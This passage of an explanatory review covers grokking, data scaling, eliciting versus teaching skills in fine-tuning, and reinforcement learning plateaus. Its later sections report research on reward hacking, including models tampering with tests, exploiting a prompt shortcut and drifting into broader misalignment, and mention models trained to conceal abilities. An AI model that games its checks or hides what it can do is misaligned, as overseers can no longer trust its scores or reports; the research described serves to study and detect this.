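Near the threshold, some networks used a mix of both mechanisms. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data before they generalised completely. Varma and colleagues put the typical threshold somewhat below 1,500 examples, while Zhu and colleagues found roughly 2,000 on the same task. Different settings may explain the gap, but stopping runs too early will also make the threshold look higher than it is.

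Run length may also explain an apparent conflict with Power and colleagues, who found that a model needed less data with weight decay on one task. Stronger weight decay makes a model switch sooner from memorising to using the rule. In runs with a fixed number of steps, it can therefore make smaller datasets sufficient without changing the critical size under unlimited training. Evidence that the critical size depends on the strength of weight decay even in very long runs would count against the theory.

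The theory predicts a sharp change only if there are no useful partial solutions between pure memorising and learning the full rule. Modular addition seems to meet this condition, but classifying reviews doesn't, which matches its gradual data scaling curve. So even if the theory is right, a developer would still have to judge whether a task has partial solutions, and Varma and colleagues offer no way to measure this.

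### How training settings create and remove a delay

Some delays have little to do with the task. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking can happen in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a weighted sum of inputs while keeping the weights small. In their simplest case, the right answer is always zero, so there is no rule to discover.

The delay comes from weights that the training data doesn't affect. If a model has 1,000 weights but only 100 examples, the examples determine its behaviour in at most 100 directions. In the other directions, the weights keep their random starting values, which cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay removes these leftovers, by multiplying them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. For inputs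 drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the test error stays above a target $c$ for at least

$$\frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{(m-n)\nu^{2}}{8mc}\right)$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of examples and $\nu^2$ is the variance of the starting weights. With 1,000 weights, 100 examples, $\eta = 1$, $\nu^2 = 1$ and a target of 0.01:

| Weight decay | Minimum steps before test error reaches 0.01 |
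|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | 12,000 |
| 0.00001 | 120,000 |

The corresponding limit for fitting the training examples is roughly 1,500 steps at all three settings. A developer could therefore lengthen the delay from almost nothing to very long without changing the task or the data. Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay, but only logarithmically. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns in small two-layer neural networks. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and that developers can avoid it without changing the type of model.

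*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) reports the same inverse relationship in transformers. Across 293 runs on small algorithmic tasks, the delay was shorter with stronger weight decay or a higher learning rate. Networks trained with a simple optimiser failed to generalise at settings where those trained with a more adaptive one reliably did. None of the paper's 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few hidden bits, had a delay, although other researchers have seen grokking on that task in two-layer networks. The task alone is therefore not enough to predict the training curve.

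Grokking can also happen without weight decay, a case that neither of these accounts of the delay covers. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model that sorts examples into two classes. One input is very faint but always indicates the right class, and many others are pure noise. The model can use the noise to fit its training examples quickly, but only the faint input helps it classify new ones.

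If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise can fit every training label exactly. No error remains that would teach the model to use the real signal, so its accuracy on new examples stays at the guessing rate however long it trains. With more examples than noise inputs, the model has to use the signal, and the length of the plateau is a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{2s\,(1-d/n)}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signal, $d$ is now the number of noise inputs and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose $s = 0.01$ and there are 360 noise inputs. With 300 examples, the model never does better than guessing. With 400, the formula gives 500 units of training time, and with 800 it gives 91. The model thus has a threshold in the number of examples and a delay that gets shorter above it, much like modular addition, but the cause is different. Halving the strength of the signal doubles the delay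 without changing the threshold.

In this model, weight decay can prevent generalisation. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and a signal strength of 0.01, the model reached 95% accuracy on new examples when weight decay was zero or very weak, but never when it was 0.001. When Gning and Dohmatob made the signal ten times stronger, the model reached 95% at every weight decay setting they tried. The best amount of weight decay therefore depends on the task, and a developer who tries only one setting may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the setting was the problem.

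### Telling the causes apart

A developer can often separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the dataset lacks essential components, more steps on the same examples won't help, but new examples will. If the model can't find the relevant positions, longer training should help even without new examples, unless the model memorises the existing ones first. If memorising the examples is more efficient than learning the rule, longer training helps only once the dataset is above the critical size. And if the settings cause the delay, changing the weight decay or learning rate should change when the jump happens, even with the same task and data.

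| Possible cause | Horizontal axis | Result that would count against it | Evidence from pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question needs many separate components | Examples | One example of each component works no better than a random sample of the same size | No direct test by Donoway and colleagues, who offer the calculation as an illustration |
| Skills must link up before the model can combine them | Computing power | The share of skills a model can combine rises steadily as links form | No direct test by Nayak and Varshney, whose account of jumps is mathematical |
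| The model must find a few relevant positions in a long input | Steps | The plateau remains when the model gets help with where to attend | Partial: changes to attention in small language models partway through pretraining |
| The rule is cheaper than memorising only above some dataset size | Examples for the threshold, steps for the delay | The threshold depends on the strength of weight decay even in very long runs | No direct test by Varma and colleagues, who used one-layer transformers trained from scratch |
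| Random starting weights fade slowly | Steps | Changing weight decay has no effect on the delay | No direct test by Xu and colleagues, who used linear models and two-layer networks |
| A faint signal competes with noise | Examples for the threshold, steps for the delay | Strengthening the signal does not shorten the plateau | No direct test by Gning and Dohmatob, who used a small solvable model |

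## Experiments on pretrained models: bringing out an existing skill versus teaching a new one

A model that starts with random weights plateaus because it lacks something the task needs, such as a component it hasn't seen yet or an attention pattern it hasn't learned. A pretrained model may already have what the task needs, so a few examples can be enough to show it which skill to use, which is called elicitation. If pretraining left out part of the skill, fine-tuning has to teach that part, and the plateau may return.

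A test score before fine-tuning can't distinguish a missing skill from an existing one that the test fails to detect. Suppose two models both score zero on a multiplication test. One can multiply but answers in full sentences, which the scoring software rejects, and the other can't multiply. Fine-tuning on twenty examples might correct the first model's answer format but not improve the second model's arithmetic.

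### A model with a known education

Researchers rarely know exactly what a model saw in pretraining. Li, Zeller and colleagues (*LittleLearner*, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a 5-billion-parameter model only on text that matched the US elementary school curriculum, up to Grade 5. They searched the filtered text for 126 phrases above that level and found matches in only 0.09% of passages. They also trained a control model of the same size on unfiltered text.

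Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths questions, and both got better at elementary school problems. On harder problems, the control model improved considerably, but LittleLearner improved only slightly, even when its reinforcement learning included advanced questions.

So a model's gains from later training depend heavily on its pretraining. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a new skill, because LittleLearner's supervised examples covered only elementary material. Advanced questions appeared only in reinforcement learning, where a model has to find right answers by itself. Li and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of data, so the small gain could reflect a ceiling or a plateau.

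The school curriculum was a poor guide to what the model could do. LittleLearner was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by single-digit numbers first.

### Measuring what a model learns in bits

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data. Donoway and colleagues proposed it partly to separate elicitation from teaching. It uses loss in bits, calculated with base-2 logarithms. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives a probability of one sixteenth, the loss is 4 bits. The loss is also the length of the shortest message from which someone with the same model could work out the right answer.

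To calculate EDL, a developer records the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, and adds up these losses over the first pass through the data. The model can then make further passes. At the end, the developer measures the average loss on held-out test examples, multiplies it by the number of training examples and subtracts the result:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

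Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before training on it, $n$ is the number of examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss. In this invented case, two models train on the same five examples:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on example 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss on example 2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Loss on example 3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Loss on example 4 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Loss on example 5 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
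| Sum | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Final test loss | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Five times the final test loss | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| EDL | 5.0 bits | 0.5 bits |

Model A needed 8 bits to encode the five answers as it learned. Once trained, it would need only 3 bits for five new answers, so it absorbed 5 bits of reusable information. Those 5 bits lowered its loss from 4.0 to 0.6, which suggests that it already had most of the skill. Model B absorbed almost no reusable information.

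Model B's EDL is lower than Model A's, so a low EDL alone isn't a sign of elicitation. It has to be low relative to the improvement from training. If the training answers are random, there is nothing to generalise, so EDL should be close to zero. It can be negative if a model memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones.

EDL also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, the model takes longer to improve, so the first-pass losses add up to a larger total. Comparisons between tasks or models therefore need to use the same training settings.

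### The two signatures

Dividing EDL by the number of examples gives the average loss during the first pass minus the final test loss. According to Donoway and colleagues, this figure falls as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a skill, because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. When fine-tuning teaches a skill, the figure can rise at first, because later examples help the model finish learning what earlier ones only began to teach.

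For example, suppose the loss on two invented tasks starts at 4 bits and drops to 1 bit in a single step, after two examples on the first task and after 1,000 on the second. With one pass through the data, EDL per example is:

| Training examples | Skill elicited after 2 examples | Skill taught after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 3 |
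| 3,000 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

The model absorbs 6 bits in total on the first task and 3,000 on the second, for the same improvement in loss. But EDL does not predict the second jump, because a developer who stopped at 500 examples would measure an EDL of zero, the same as with random answers.

The signatures describe the shape of a learning curve, so they can't prove what a model knew beforehand. If loss follows a power law from the first example with an exponent $b$ below 1, EDL per example is $b/(1-b)$ times the reducible loss and falls as the number of examples grows. A model that learned a new task along such a curve would show the signature of elicitation.

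A rise in EDL per example also doesn't imply a jump. In Donoway and colleagues' coupon-collector model, EDL per example rises until the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of components, or about 90 examples for 50 components. Yet the average test loss falls smoothly from the start, because each component contributes to the loss separately.

### Tests on arithmetic and other tasks

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of pretrained models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When models already had a skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of their best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

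The most convincing test changed what the model knew beforehand. In companion experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, models first learned a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator signs, and then trained on the target task. Learning the skill first cut the information they needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the results changed from the pattern seen when teaching a new skill to the pattern seen when eliciting an existing one. Since the target task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain the change.

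These experiments covered models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. EDL fell close to zero when the researchers shuffled the answers, as it should. But a drop in bits doesn't show whether accuracy climbed gradually or jumped, so the evidence is stronger for the role of prior knowledge than for any particular shape of data scaling curve.

EDL may also help detect when an adapter is too small. In the same experiments, adapters' performance dropped below that of full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

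### Large gains from very small changes

If a model already has a skill, bringing it out should require only a small change to its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by training a small number of randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10–100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

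At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, and the practical limit is probably lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that limit applied here, 100 parameters could store about 13 dates of birth. A change that small could hardly contain a new skill in mathematics, so most of the skill must have been in the model already.

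The recovered share followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve when plotted against the number of trained parameters. The curve therefore doesn't show that performance jumps as the dataset grows.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach. They looked for the shortest program that could use the pretrained model to reach a given score. The program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights.

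On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the study's three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times longer raised it only to 78.4%, and even longer ones brought no substantial improvement. The shortest programs in the study tended to be prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, so not all of these gains came from fine-tuning.

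A little information can bring out most of a skill, while the last few points of accuracy take much more. This helps reconcile the result with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps rising over thousands of examples. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

### Few examples, but only for some models

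In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was enough to give the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved.

One explanation is that the larger model already had most of the skill. A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also produced substantial gains in 32-billion-parameter models, so having more weights to adjust doesn't fully explain the larger model's result.

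But this comparison varies model size at a fixed number of examples, so it doesn't show what the smaller models would do with more data. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small pretrained models on increasing amounts of written reasoning about programming problems. Performance first fell, then rose by a larger amount with each doubling of the data. If the smaller Qwen models behave the same way, a trial with 29 examples would test them while their performance was still falling.

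He and colleagues' result is one of the clearest departures from smooth improvement in ordinary fine-tuning. They started from pretrained models and measured performance against the number of examples. Performance dipped and then improved at an accelerating rate, rather than staying flat and then jumping.

A model's earlier training matters as well as its size. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), small general-purpose models improved quickly under reinforcement learning with large adapters, but the performance of heavily specialised small models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, collapsed.

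### New facts

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it has to learn facts like this from the training data. Training on them is a clear case of teaching the model something new.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights on biographies of invented people. The models soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to connect facts with individuals. The length of this plateau, measured in training steps, was almost proportional to the number of people.

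During the plateau, the models were learning to attend to a person's name when predicting a fact about them. Supplying attention patterns from a model that had already passed this stage removed the plateau. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened it.

A pretrained language model can already look up facts by name, so it may not go through this plateau again when it learns new facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, forgetting was the harder problem, because training on facts about new people quickly damaged what the model knew about the old ones.

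The wording of the examples matters as well as their number. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained two small models on facts about invented people and then tested them with new wording. The scores below are the share of completely right answers.

| Biographies per person | Pythia-160M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
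| 1 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 81.3% | 83.4% |

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this gap, because it appears even in the first token of the answer. With one biography per person, the models got that token right more than 95% of the time in the training text but only 14–15% of the time with new wording. The experiment has no results for two, three or four biographies, so it can't show whether the improvement is sudden. It also used models trained on the synthetic biographies rather than a broadly pretrained model.

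Teaching a model something new can produce a plateau in the data scaling curve, but doesn't guarantee one. If the training data teaches many separate facts and each question needs only one of them, the curve should usually be gradual, as in the coupon-collector model.

### Examples that fine-tuning fails to teach

Sometimes a model fails to learn even the examples it trains on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models until training loss stopped improving, then tested them on their training data. Across ten datasets, the models had not learned an average of 15.3% of the examples.

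They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and generally counted it as unlearned if the model never chose the right option in five attempts. Fine-tuning used the original free-text answers, so some failures may be due to the change of format.

The researchers identify five causes. The pretrained model may lack background knowledge, or the new data may contradict what it learned before. The fine-tuning examples may also contradict each other, later examples may overwrite earlier ones, or rare and complex patterns may get too little training.

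These causes call for different remedies. If a model hasn't learned the concepts in a medical question, more similar questions may not help, but training on background documents might. Xue and colleagues collect documents about the missing facts and continue pretraining on a mixture of those documents and general text. If the examples contradict each other, more documents won't help, and the developer has to fix the data.

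A good average score can hide these failures. If the 15% of examples the model didn't learn all involved one concept, fine-tuning on a later dataset that teaches it could make scores jump on questions that need it.

Short training runs are also poor at showing whether a skill is slow to develop or permanently stuck. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small pretrained models and retrained them to recover lost skills. Curves fitted to short runs suggested that maths performance in Qwen and SmolLM2 would plateau at 10% and 4% of its original level. With 4.48 million tokens of training, it reached 29% and 34%. For a Llama model, the fitted curve predicted full recovery, but the actual figure was 58%.

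Sometimes a model fails to learn a task because of the training method. In the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, a two-layer model that had failed to learn multiplication with standard training reached 99% accuracy after a change to its training.

### When a quick gain doesn't reveal a hidden skill

A rapid rise in performance is evidence of a latent skill, but it can also come from learning the answer format. Suppose every answer in a multiplication dataset starts with the same five-token phrase, followed by three digits. Before fine-tuning, a model might have a loss of 2 bits on each token of the phrase and 3.3 bits on each digit, or about 20 bits in total. Learning the phrase alone would halve the loss, even if the model still guessed every digit.

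On a graph, this looks like early success at multiplication. It also raises EDL at first, but the effect fades once the model has learned the format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately first. Otherwise, a developer could mistake the end of format learning for the limit of the model's ability.

Easy tasks cause a similar problem. After very few examples, a model can learn to reply "blue" whenever it sees a certain made-up word, although it can't have known that rule beforehand. A small EDL means that the model needed little new information, which is true both when fine-tuning brings out a hidden skill and when it teaches a simple new rule. A small EDL alone therefore can't be used to tell the two apart.

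When a pretrained model learns a task quickly, running the same training on a model without the relevant background can help show whether the task is easy or pretraining had already supplied much of what the model needed. If the model without that background learns just as quickly, the task is probably easy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared a pretrained Olmo3-7B with a version that had random weights. The pretrained model's best result on GSM8K was 67.6%, while the random version's was 1.1%, so the task was not easy, and pretraining had supplied most of what the model needed.

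A model may also learn a shortcut. In multiplication, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to get that digit right without being able to multiply. Deng et al. (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that models learn similar simple patterns first and add more complex ones later. A better test would score each digit separately and include numbers longer than those in training.

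Researchers can check their methods on models whose hidden skills they already know about. *The Elicitation Game*, for example, trained models to conceal certain abilities. If a method can't distinguish those models from ones that lack the skill, it shouldn't reassure anyone about a commercial model.

### Why the timing of a jump matters for safety

A jump after a few examples differs from a jump after a long plateau. If ten examples bring out a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of it already, and almost anyone who can fine-tune the model could do the same. But a small trial has a good chance of finding such a skill if the developer uses suitable examples and a large enough test.

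If a dangerous skill appears only after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, someone first has to collect or generate them. That makes misuse harder, but a trial with 5,000 examples could miss the danger. The barrier may not last, because one group could publish a dataset that everyone else can use.

For models with downloadable weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest comparing how much information a dangerous task requires with and without the model. If the two figures are similar, releasing the model doesn't make the task much easier. But nobody can calculate either figure exactly. An experiment can show that 500 bytes are enough to bring out a skill, but failing to do so with fewer doesn't prove that it's impossible.

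## Reinforcement learning runs: long plateaus, sudden gains and the onset of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model has almost nothing to learn from until some attempts succeed. Its score can stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then jump. Training can also reinforce reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

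Researchers usually plot these runs against training steps and do not vary the number of problems, so the jumps they find are not evidence of a threshold in the number of examples.

### Why a model that never succeeds barely learns

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt scores zero, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

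Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and makes 16 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{16}\approx 0.0016$$

So the model learns from only about one problem in 625. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates, with 48 problems per training step.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success | Average successes per step |
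|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 77 |

At the lowest rate, the model succeeds about once every 13 steps. If training on those few successes eventually raises the rate to 1 in 100, the model will have a hundred times as many successes per step to learn from. Learning therefore speeds up as the model improves, which can produce a long plateau followed by a steep rise.

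### A plateau of about 450 steps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced such a curve with a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. The model had to write each factory as a short program in a language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a particular sequence of colours.

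Before training, the model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. It did not improve when training rewarded only complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This score levelled off after about 100 steps, and the model still produced a complete solution less than once in 10,000 attempts.

However, the partial credit had made a few successes possible. When Sun and colleagues went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved all 100 puzzles in the test set.

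The training set had 742 puzzles, and each step used 48 of them, so the model went through the whole set about 29 times during the plateau. It got past the plateau by training longer on the same puzzles, without any new ones. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the run with smaller or larger training sets, so their results don't show whether 100 puzzles would have been enough.

A similar jump occurred on a more familiar kind of programming task, writing a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving containers. The model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so this run rewarded only complete solutions from the start. After a long plateau, the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model did well on new combinations of the skills it had practised, such as a moving container with gravity, but almost always failed when the balls followed special repeating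 paths.

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, also had a plateau followed by a jump on the factory puzzles. In a run on another puzzle family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned the task and then lost much of its ability when training continued. A developer who tested only the final version would have missed what the model could do earlier in the run.

### What shortened the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried to make successes more frequent or more useful. One method saved the model's correct solutions and showed them to the model when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the rise after it was slower. Another method showed the model which test cases its program had failed and let it continue. This also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable.

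Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some kinds of puzzle worked. The model learned the target family after practising on puzzles that also involved matching colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that involved treating the colours as binary numbers.

On one harder family of tasks, the model never produced a complete solution, and partial credit rose a little and then levelled off. The successful run had looked much the same until its jump.

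It is also unclear whether training taught the model a new skill or made a very rare one common. Even 12,800 failures in a row (128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles) would be compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 4,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the second explanation in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. After training, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, but 16 attempts would have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time.

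### Why long tasks wait for shorter ones

Most training sets contain problems of varying difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved that the gaps between difficulty levels can determine whether training stalls. In their simplified task, a model reads a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, then applies the operations in order. For instance, the states could be arrangements of a pack of cards, and the operations could be ways of rearranging them. The model earns a reward only if the final state is right.

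The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. It only has to learn which operation in the list belongs to each step, and its attention starts out evenly spread.
- Applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state, so a reward is a reliable sign that the working was correct.
- The number of possible states, $d$, is very large.
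- Each update equals its exact average over all possible problems and attempts, as if the model had unlimited data.

Let $\Delta$ measure how reliably the model carries out each step. It is the probability of the right next state minus the probability of any one unrelated state. The chance of a correct final answer is then roughly $\Delta^L$, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

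$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor is tiny when the model is unreliable and the task is long. With $\Delta = 0.8$, a model gets 33% of five-step tasks right but only 0.04% of 35-step tasks. The second factor is tiny when the model has almost mastered the task and so has few mistakes to learn from.

Longer lists also make each step less reliable, because the model's attention is spread over more operations. Suppose the model gives the right operation 20 times as much weight as each of the others. The right operation then gets 83% of the attention in a list of five, 59% in a list of 15 and 37% in a list of 35. Long tasks therefore need much more focused attention, and the model can learn this from short tasks, where it already succeeds some of the time.

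Huang and colleagues considered a mixture with equal shares of several lengths, where each length is $R$ times the one before. They measured the plateau from the point where the model gets 99% of tasks right at one length to the point where it gets 1% right at the next. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, its length in steps is

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C-1}\quad\text{for large gaps, and at most}\quad\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R}-1}\quad\text{for small ones.}$$

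Here $L_{\max}$ is the longest length, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $C$ is a constant that describes the pretrained part of the model and also sets the shortest length. With $d = 100$, $C = 5$ and $R = 3$, $d$ raised to its exponent is 100 million in the first formula and about 56 in the second. These figures show how much the size of the gap can matter, though they are not step counts.

The model learns from short tasks only while it still gets some of them wrong. If the next tasks in the mixture are much longer, the model has almost mastered the short ones before its attention is focused enough to succeed on the long ones. Progress then becomes extremely slow until the model starts to succeed on the long tasks, which it then masters quickly. If the next tasks are only a little longer, the model starts to succeed on them while it is still learning from the shorter ones. A mixture with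 small gaps between task lengths can therefore shorten a long plateau considerably.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem in the same setting because the training data gives the correct state after every step. The model can learn long tasks without first getting a whole answer right by luck. A plateau in a reinforcement learning run may therefore be a poor guide to how many worked examples are needed to teach the same skill.

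Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on multiplication with pretrained Qwen models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. In mixed training with small gaps between lengths, the models learned one length after another. With larger gaps, training went through long plateaus, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

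The theory treats difficulty as length alone, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may need rare skills that easy ones don't. In the factory puzzles, two practice sets of similar difficulty had opposite effects, so a mixture also needs problems that use the right skills.

### Why ordinary runs often look smooth

Large reinforcement learning runs can still follow predictable curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems a model solves, plotted against the logarithm of the amount of computation used in training. The fits generally leave out about the first 1,500 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) because including them makes the fits less stable, but this omission could hide an early plateau.

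The curves also average over 1,000 problems, which can hide jumps on the hardest ones. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that a model never solves before training. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves to their own runs and found that the curves' accuracy in predicting later performance depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

### How reward hacking takes over

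A successful hack earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training reinforces it too. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied this in two small pretrained models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems and deliberately left the tests open to tampering, but never told the models to tamper.

Both models went through three phases:

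| Training steps | Main behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 0–10 | Many attempts to tamper with the tests | Most attempts fail |
| About 10–25 | Mostly honest attempts | Few correct solutions |
| From about 25 | Tampering by a different method | Hacking succeeds and dominates the rest of the run |

The pattern appeared in both models with all five seeds, so it was not the result of one unlucky run. The success rate of hacking changed suddenly, but attempts were common from the first step. Someone who counted only successful hacks would have missed this early sign, and someone who checked only at step 20 might have concluded that the models had stopped trying to cheat.

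Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because the models earned too little reward from honest work. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits generally made successful hacking start earlier in both models.

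GRPO helps explain this because it reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can't solve honestly. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds by hacking and the rest fail, the hack gets a score of about 3.9. If ten honest attempts also succeed, the same hack gets only about 0.7.

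The reward curve alone can fail to show the onset of reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a shortcut to the reward. The model's reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. Its score on a version of the test without the shortcut peaked at about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

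### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can also spread a trait that the reward doesn't target, if the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, described this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is the covariance between the two:

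$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

If 10% of answers show a trait, and one training step makes those answers 20% more likely on average, the share rises to 12%, whether or not the trait helped the model earn the reward.

The same equation shows how a jump can occur without any threshold. Suppose a trait starts in 0.1% of answers, and each step makes answers with the trait 20% more likely relative to the others. It takes about 26 steps to reach 10% of answers, but only 24 more to reach 90%. On a graph with a linear scale, this looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the trait had the same advantage at every step.

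Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely predicted the change over 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates.

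### Does broader misalignment follow reward hacking?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its own coding environments also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding tests. This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute, using two Olmo models, two GPT-OSS models and programming problems whose scoring had three known flaws.

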